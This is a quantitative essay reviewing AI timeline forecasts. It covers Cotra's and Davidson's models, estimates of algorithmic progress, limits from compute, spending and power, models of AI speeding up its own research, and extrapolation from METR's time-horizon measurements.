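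Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on price. Cotra's yearly rate for spending growth makes her forecast look less accurate than it was, because she applied that rate only after 2025. Before then she expected a steeper rise, with the largest training run costing $1 billion by 2025. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she and Davidson expected to be about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%.

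Alexander also writes that the two of them expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This looks like a slip, because in his review 3.6 is Epoch's figure for growth in *physical* computation, and Cotra's own inputs multiply to only about 2.4.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the distance from there to AGI at twelve orders of magnitude. The basic formula gives the wait at each growth rate:

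| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Years added if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 1.0 |

Starting from 2020, the first row ends in about 2052, which was Cotra's median. The second ends in 2042, which also suggests that she did not use a rate of 3.6. The third ends in 2032.

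Replacing 2.4 with 10.7 brings AGI forward by twenty years. Cotra would have had to overestimate the requirement by a factor of almost forty million for correcting it alone to have the same effect. Yet she put far more work into the requirement, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model.

Alexander is roughly right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. With threefold algorithmic progress and her other inputs unchanged, the wait falls from about 32 years to 16. But correcting only physical computation lowers it to 18, so that error made her date too late by nearly as much as the first.

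The computing requirement still matters because the medians of Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, a range that would take more than twelve years to cover even at 10.7-fold annual growth. The growth rate also matters less as the gap between available and required computation narrows. When two orders of magnitude remain, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the remaining wait by half.

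### Why an old image classifier misled Cotra

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers started from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. They trained a series of later designs on the same photographs, stopped each one when it became as accurate as AlexNet, and counted the FLOP it had used. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

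Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, which many researchers were trying to improve directly. Researchers could not do the same for transformative AI, because no such system existed to test improvements on. Training one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

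These worries are sensible, but they explain only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. If Cotra had used that rate unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken about 24 years.

The rest of the error came from the study's choice of task. It measured progress starting with AlexNet, which left out all the progress that made AlexNet possible, so Hernandez and Brown expected their result to be an underestimate. They guessed that scaling up a simple game-playing program from 2013 to match AlphaGo could easily have taken at least a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Such savings come when someone first achieves a new ability, which is what frontier developers are always trying to do.

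After that, the easy ways to save computing power run out. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers also stop aiming for the old target. They design a new classifier to be as accurate as possible at the end of training, so how soon it passes AlexNet is incidental.

The study itself contains some evidence against this explanation. The researchers repeated the exercise with ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, and found a halving time of 17 months. If difficulty were the only factor, progress should have been faster on the harder target. The rate also seems to vary by subject. In machine translation, a new design called the transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less computation, a halving about every six months. Cotra had that figure available in 2020, and translation was arguably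 a better guide than image classification for a forecast about general intelligence.

Even for image classifiers, the estimated halving time depends on the method. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many classifiers and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to more than two years. One reason they give for the difference is that their method also captures improvements in the software that runs networks on graphics chips.

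### How fast are algorithms improving now?

The threefold figure in Alexander's comparison is close to the result of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, its amount of training data and its error at predicting text. They then fitted a scaling law with time built into it:

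$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data and $t$ the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are fitted constants. According to this equation, a model built $t$ years later performs as if it had $e^{at}$ times as many parameters and $e^{bt}$ times as much data. Training computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so efficiency grows by a factor of $e^{a+b}$ each year. The fitted growth is 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months.

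The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but the companies with the most computation may also have the best researchers, and the fit can't fully separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they exclude the later training that teaches models to reason through a problem.

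A more direct method is to pick a level of ability, note how much computation the first model to reach it used, and look for later models that match it with less. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to check a more elaborate estimate. They found that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They had few data points and called the method "quite unreliable".

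A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, trusts the direct method more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies it to models from 2023 to 2025, using a score that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the score, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. On a weighted average of the slopes, the computation needed falls about 60-fold a year, and on the median it falls 16-fold. The individual slopes run from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as a sign that the method doesn't work, though the commenter still expected the computation needed for a high score to fall about thirteenfold over the following year.

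A company catching up to an existing model can train on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with about 3% of the training computation. The company at the frontier has no better model to copy. Later models may also score well because their developers prepared them for the benchmarks, or because they use more computation to answer each question.

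Catch-up rates may not apply at the frontier. The MIRI researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year. If that rate had held at the frontier since 2020 while physical computation grew fivefold a year, effective compute would have grown a hundredfold a year, and developers would have covered the entire gap of twelve orders of magnitude by 2026. Nobody has built AGI, so either frontier progress was slower or the gap was larger.

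| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Models matching earlier frontier models | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Models matching earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

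Prices offer a partial check on estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Restricting the data to openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware left a decline of about threefold a year. This figure is for running models rather than training them, so it counts against the highest estimates without ruling them out.

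In February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on both Epoch estimates, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He said his answer might vary from day to day. His guess includes the later stages of training, which could explain why it is higher than the 2024 result. A forecaster who enters 3.0 in a model is using a number near the bottom of Ho's interval.

### Gains that depend on scale

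GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs aren't that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other AI models. He also suspects that some of it is a side effect of building bigger models.

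Most of the evidence for that second explanation comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved parts with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other innovations from published research brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

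The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with size, from about eightfold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. The team extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend for notable AI models, which is well below what the largest runs used. At that scale, switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Better balancing of model size against data gave another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. With everything else included, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from those two changes. For a model trained with only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain over the same years might be just twentyfold.

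A measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new but train larger transformers every year. Their models become more efficient each year relative to an LSTM of the same size, by about 63% in one of the team's calculations, but no more efficient than last year's transformer design. A forecaster who attributes the 63% to new inventions will expect it to continue even if the models stop growing.

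An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the problem in two equations. Let $T$ be training computation, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $C$ the resulting capability. The usual model makes capability track effective compute, $C = A \times T$. An extreme alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. If $A$ is already larger than $T$, improving $A$ a hundredfold changes nothing until developers build bigger computers.

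The experiments behind this idea are small. The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the team extrapolated from them by about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that AI improved over the year before his post without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. And researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because that is where they were looking, and they might look elsewhere if computation stopped growing.

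### Is it all Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model rested almost entirely on the assumption that this fall would continue. If it does, the argument goes, someone will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, so the detailed work on anchors adds little.

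Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra also assumed no meteor would hit the Earth first. He argued that her model was still useful because, given those assumptions, it calculated when there would be enough computation for AGI. He added that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption that the law would hold won't have mattered much.

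The meteor comparison understates how much Cotra's forecast depends on the price of computation. Her forecast would move by years if prices fell slightly faster or slower, whereas a small change in the chance of a meteor would hardly affect it. Falling prices supplied nearly a third of the yearly growth in her forecast, and their share would have risen once spending reached a ceiling. Alexander is right, however, that the trend can't give a date without an estimate of how much computation is required.

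He also credits nostalgebraist with noticing, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra admitted to having done "very little research" on the subject. Nostalgebraist was right in his broader complaint that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has looked at closely, though he picked the wrong number as his main example.

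According to Epoch's latest figures, rising budgets account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, and cheaper chips for only about a seventh. In 2026, a stronger version of the objection would be that these models depend mainly on the assumption that spending will keep rising.

### Money, chips and power

That assumption can't hold for long. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion in 2026, at that rate one would cost $150 billion in 2030, over $500 billion in 2031, and more than the world economy produces in a year by 2036.

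Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while the computation in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest runs can keep outgrowing the supply only by taking a larger share of it. If the largest run used 1% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026 and that share doubled every year, the largest run would need all of the new supply in under seven years. Companies would run short of chips well before that, because they also need them for experiments and for serving customers.

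Longer training runs can make up some of the difference, but only for a while. A developer that spends two years on one run risks finishing behind a rival that started a year later with better chips and algorithms.

Power and construction limit how quickly companies can use the chips they buy. The largest known AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so much of the computing power for 2028 is already under construction or planned. This makes computing power fairly easy to forecast a year or two ahead. Epoch thinks current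 trends can continue through 2030.

To estimate how much a slowdown would delay AGI, suppose each H100 equivalent at Colossus 2 does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second. A 100-day run on the whole site would then use about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold per year since 2020, this is equivalent to about $4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, which leaves 4.4 of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude.

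If physical computation keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, developers reach AGI in a little under four years. If budgets stop growing, physical computation grows only 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve. AGI then takes almost seven years if algorithms still improve threefold a year. But if that threefold gain was entirely a by-product of the fivefold growth in computation, it shrinks to about 1.3-fold, and AGI takes about fifteen years. A freeze in spending would therefore delay AGI by about three years on the usual model and by about eleven if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

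## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

AI now does part of the research that produces better algorithms. If AI makes researchers more productive, algorithms improve faster, which makes the next AI systems more capable and speeds up research again. A model that fixes algorithmic progress at threefold a year leaves out this feedback loop, so modellers add a term that makes the rate of progress depend on how capable AI already is.

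### A growth equation for algorithms

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it relates algorithmic efficiency $A$ to research effort $R$:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures diminishing returns, or how much harder the next improvement becomes because researchers make the easy ones first.

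If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, then once algorithms are ten times as efficient, the same team makes proportional progress $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$ times more slowly. A company therefore has to expand its research effort 6.3-fold to keep its pace. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous because research drives it, but it lasts only while research effort keeps growing. In the long run, each doubling of effort yields $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency, or 1.25 in this example.

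If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, then $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which is $A^{0.2}$ with the exponents above, so progress accelerates even without new human researchers or chips. If $\beta$ were larger than $\lambda$, progress would slow down despite full automation.

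Research also takes computation, because somebody has to test the ideas. A common way to combine labour $L$, human or artificial, with computation $C$ is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where both start at 1 and $\rho$ measures how well one can replace the other. As $\rho$ approaches zero, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold, and there is no ceiling. If $\rho$ is −0.5, the same increase raises effort only 3.3-fold, and even unlimited labour can't raise it more than fourfold, because the extra researchers wait for computers. The equal weights are only for illustration. Davidson used −0.5 in his model, a value from the economic cases he considered most similar.

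### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 by replacing her fixed growth rates with equations like Jones's, for chips as well as algorithms, and by letting AI take over a growing share of work before AGI arrives. He set the median training requirement at $10^{36}$ FLOP with early-2020s algorithms, between the medians of Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

The model counts each cognitive task in proportion to its economic value. AI counts as able to do a task if a business could profitably hand the task to AI after no more than a year of adjustment. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 20% of this work would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to do all of it, which puts the requirement for 20% at $10^{32}$ FLOP.

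He was very unsure how large this gap is, and his distribution for it runs from one to nine orders of magnitude. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If no amount of training would let a chimpanzee do a fifth of human work, then making a model three times larger, which takes about ten times as much computation to train, might be enough to cross the gap. But AI has different strengths from people, such as memorising huge amounts of text, so it may do the most suitable fifth of the work long before the rest. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, and the methods that achieved this were far from general intelligence.

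Investment creates a second feedback loop. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. He assumed investors would realise this potential at a single moment, which he called "wake-up", and spending would then climb about as fast as munitions spending in wartime or chip spending in the industry's biggest booms.

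With his best-guess settings, the model predicted AGI around 2040. He gave even odds that AI would go from handling 20% of cognitive tasks to handling all of them in under three years. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research made that period about 2.5 times shorter.

The acceleration is strongest at the end, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose a company trains an AGI with $10^{32}$ FLOP over four months. A tenth of the same computers could then run about 100 million copies, if each needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second. Davidson guessed that doubling software efficiency would by then take about four million researcher-years, up from 40,000 in the early 2020s. A hundred million AI researchers could do that in weeks, if they could work in parallel and had enough computation for experiments.

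The date of AGI is less sensitive to the loop than this example suggests. One critic of the model thought Davidson had underestimated duplicated effort and lowered the exponent $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.1, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 7%. Even so, full automation moved only from 2040 to 2045. A reader of the critique doubted that the penalty for duplicated effort should apply to AI tools that make each researcher faster, since those tools don't add people who could duplicate one another's work.

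### Letting the economy choose its investment

Davidson set spending growth by hand, with one rate before wake-up and a higher one after it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates spending within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, chip research, algorithm research and ordinary capital to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy grows and the planner can spend more on AI.

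In *GATE*, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With Davidson's numbers, it would be 20% at $10^{32}$ FLOP, 60% at $10^{34}$ and 100% at $10^{36}$. *GATE* also includes obstacles to growth that Cotra's model left out. Doubling the rate at which the world adds chips more than quadruples the extra cost, about 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and research slows as hardware and software approach physical limits.

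This lets users test how a tax on chips or a shortage of factories would change the date. But the planner represents competing companies poorly. In the basic version, it knows in advance how much computation full automation takes, so uncertainty about that amount never holds back its investment. Epoch offers optional settings that add uncertainty or make research look less rewarding, which are meant to make the planner behave more like real investors.

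The bigger limitation for modelling the feedback loop is that *GATE* measures research effort in dollars, so a million dollars buys the same amount of effort whether people or AI systems do the work. The model can therefore show AI making the world richer and that wealth funding more research, but it can't directly show a fixed budget buying more research as AI researchers get cheaper.

### From 2040 to 2028

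In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with two changes. He replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's, so that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year instead of 2.5-fold. He also set a new training requirement, based on his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
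| 2.5% of research tasks already automated, only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

His overall figure of 2030 is an average that also includes a slower scenario, which ends in 2035.

The measured inputs therefore account for only about half of the change. The rest comes from the 2.5% automation figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground empirically. He estimated that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet represented about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which lowers the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP.

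The exact starting share matters little. Davidson put two of the six orders of magnitude between 1% and 20%, and the other four between 20% and full automation. If each doubling of the share up to 20% takes the same growth in effective compute, a starting share of 1% gives a requirement of $10^{33}$ FLOP and a share of 10% gives about $3 \times 10^{31}$. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it covers that difference in less than a year and a half.

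The forecast depends far more on whether the 2024 systems did any of a researcher's work. In Davidson's original numbers, 1% automation takes $10^{30}$ FLOP, a thousand times more than Crox's estimate for those systems, so they should have been able to do almost none of it. If they did even 1%, the requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP has to be lowered by about three orders of magnitude, but if they only saved researchers some typing, it can stand, along with the date of late 2034.

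Crox's best evidence came from a set of METR research engineering problems, on which the top models of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts given four hours. When both had more time, people improved much more than the models. Problems with clear scores are also probably easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job. These results make a share of zero hard to defend, but they don't establish 2.5%.

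### A model with eight parameters

Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. Thomas Kwa built a much smaller one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. It has two equations:

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f(t) = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E_{hac})\big)$$

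The first equation is Jones's equation with research effort written out as labour and computation. The second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 without reaching either.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Algorithmic efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| $f$ | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
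| $L$ | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| $C$ | Computation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| $\alpha$, $\zeta$ | Response of research to labour and to computation | Add up to 0.8 to 1, with labour making up 12% to 35% of the sum |
| $\beta$ | Diminishing returns | 0.3 to 1 |
| $v$ | Speed at which capability turns into automation | $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2 |
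| $E_{hac}$ | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the other values |

The feedback comes from the term $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of the work that AI can do. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of those hours' work in almost no time. People then have only 20 hours of work left, so the project goes five times as fast, which is $1/(1-0.8)$. At 90% the speedup is ten, and at 99% it is a hundred. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so the feedback loop looks weak for years and then strengthens quickly.

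The exponent $\alpha$ considerably reduces this effect. It is about 0.21 with values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of only $100^{0.21} \approx 2.6$.

Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one passage and mid-2032 in another. A rough calculation shows that little of this result comes from feedback. With the middle values of $f$ and $1/v$, AI needs about two million times more effective compute to reach 99%. If algorithms kept improving fivefold a year and computation kept growing 2.6-fold, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. It takes roughly a year longer in the full model, because feedback doesn't quite make up for diminishing returns and the slower growth in staff and computers after 2029.

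Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative: AI never does quite all of the research, automated tasks can't make up for slow human ones, and the time horizons of AI systems don't grow faster than exponentially. His formula also includes a simplification that makes it less conservative, because it lets labour and computation replace each other more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

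The date is most sensitive to $\beta$ and $v$. Setting $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation alone would delay it to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated took more than 37 times as much effective compute. The division between labour and computation hardly matters, because both grow quickly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

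That is stronger than his evidence allows. He describes the parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. His model's agreement with more complicated ones shows that their extra equations don't change the answer much, but it doesn't independently support the parameter values they share. METR also says that the model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI did so little research before 2025 that the main effect would barely show.

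### How much research does AI already do?

Kwa guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Crox's central scenario had about 10% at the end of 2025. They define the share somewhat differently, but the disagreement also reflects how poor the data is. If the speedup equals $1/(1-f)$, each published estimate of AI's effect on productivity implies a value of $f$:

| Evidence | Speedup | Implied $f$ |
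|---|---|---|
| METR's uplift study, which METR thought was biased low | 1.04 to 1.2 | 4% to 17% |
| METR's 2026 survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
| Anthropic staff on Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 75% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 | 88% |

In the rough calculation above, changing the current speedup from 1.2 to 4 brings 99% automation forward by about three years.

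The highest figures are the least trustworthy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from people pasting in short snippets from chatbots to agents writing entire files. When code takes so little effort to write, engineers can merge a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, so eight times the code can't mean eight times the research. The 4x figure comes from employees rating their own productivity with their company's product, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as very likely too high.

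Spending is harder to inflate than a survey answer. OpenAI published a chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and July and roughly $600 in late August. The researchers presumably find the agents useful, though OpenAI may encourage them to spend more than the work justifies in order to promote its own models.

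AI has had less impressive results in direct tests of its ability to do research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went into ideas that failed.

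One explanation is that agents find the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can only reach the low branches, it picks many apples in its first hour but few by its tenth. A forecaster who extrapolates from the first hour will overestimate how many apples it will pick.

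### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors tried to measure the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and computation stopped growing. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

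The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number is the increase in research effort from one more point on the index, so it has to be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

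For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the loop would sustain itself. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and a fourfold productivity gain by the time of Mythos Preview. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded.

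A loop below the threshold can still speed up algorithmic progress considerably. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. Research effort then grows at its outside rate plus 0.56 times the growth rate of algorithms. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without the loop. If the true speedup was twofold instead of fourfold, the product is 0.28 and algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast.

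This conclusion could also easily change. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, while research effort triples, the first ratio becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the index rose by fewer than about eight points in the seven months when Anthropic's employees reported going from 1.25x to 4x, their answers imply more than 15% per point.

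But making engineering four times faster speeds up research by less than that, because people's work is only one input. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle number, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold.

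OpenAI's spending chart allows a crude check. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in the speedrun study, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. If the company spent nothing on experiments, agents at $600 a day would be a third of the total, which gives 10% per point at most. The true share must be far lower, because experiments are expensive. But the factor of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from 2023 research, and agent spending quadrupled within about two months, so the result could soon change.

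In a METR research note (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the link from AI capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

### Will computation hold it back?

Even AI systems that are very good at research would have to wait for experiments to run. In 2024, only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If progress needs more and more experiments, millions of AI researchers would soon have to wait for the same chips.

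Kwa thinks this matters little before AI does nearly all the research, because in his model the balance between labour and computation shifts by a factor of only 10 to 100. The formula from the start of this section partly supports him. With 10 times as much labour, research effort rises 3.2-fold if labour and computation replace each other fairly easily, and 2.3-fold if $\rho$ is −0.5. With 100 times as much labour, it rises 10-fold in the first case and 3.3-fold in the second. A bottleneck would therefore slow his fastest scenarios most and make little difference to the slower ones, in which computation keeps up with labour.

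In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the September paper, tried to measure $\rho$ from how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computation as relative prices changed. Their results were inconclusive. A major difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the final training run. AI researchers can test many ideas on existing chips if a small experiment shows whether an idea will work at full scale, but not if each test has to be nearly as large as the final run.

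Cunningham and colleagues propose that the companies find out more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, which would be expensive. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress but doubling both would add a lot, adding AI researchers without adding chips won't speed up progress much.

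## Extrapolating measured performance to a threshold

Cotra and Davidson stated the requirement for AGI as an amount of computation, which nobody can observe until someone has built AGI. Another approach uses AI systems' test scores. The forecaster picks a score that has been rising steadily, decides what score an AI would need to do a given job, and extends the trend to that score.

AI Futures Project switched to this approach because it thought that benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It chose METR's time horizon, which it considered the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the horizon is now $H_0$, doubles every $T$ months and has to reach $H^*$, the wait is

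$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

Going from 14-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) requires about 7.2 doublings, or 29 months if each doubling takes four months. The forecaster still has to choose a threshold, $H^*$, but it is now a length of task, which is easier to think about than $10^{36}$ FLOP.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each one takes a skilled person. It times people who complete the task, or estimates the time if nobody has. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems and records which ones they complete. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that AI systems complete the vast majority of tasks that take people under a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results. A simple version is

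$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/H)^k}$$

where $h$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the AI's chance of success and $k$ is how steeply success falls off. When $h$ equals $H$, the chance is one half, so $H$ is the 50% time horizon. If $H$ is four hours and $k$ is 1, the AI's 80% horizon is one hour.

An AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

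METR's original report found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about every three and a half months in the last year or so of that period. The faster rate was based on only a few models, but later models roughly matched it. When Daniel Filan interviewed Lifland, they put the best horizon at about 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had been around two hours a year earlier, which implies a doubling about every four months. According to AI Futures Project, by April 2026 Kokotajlo was using a doubling time of four months and Lifland four and a half, down from five and a half for both in December.

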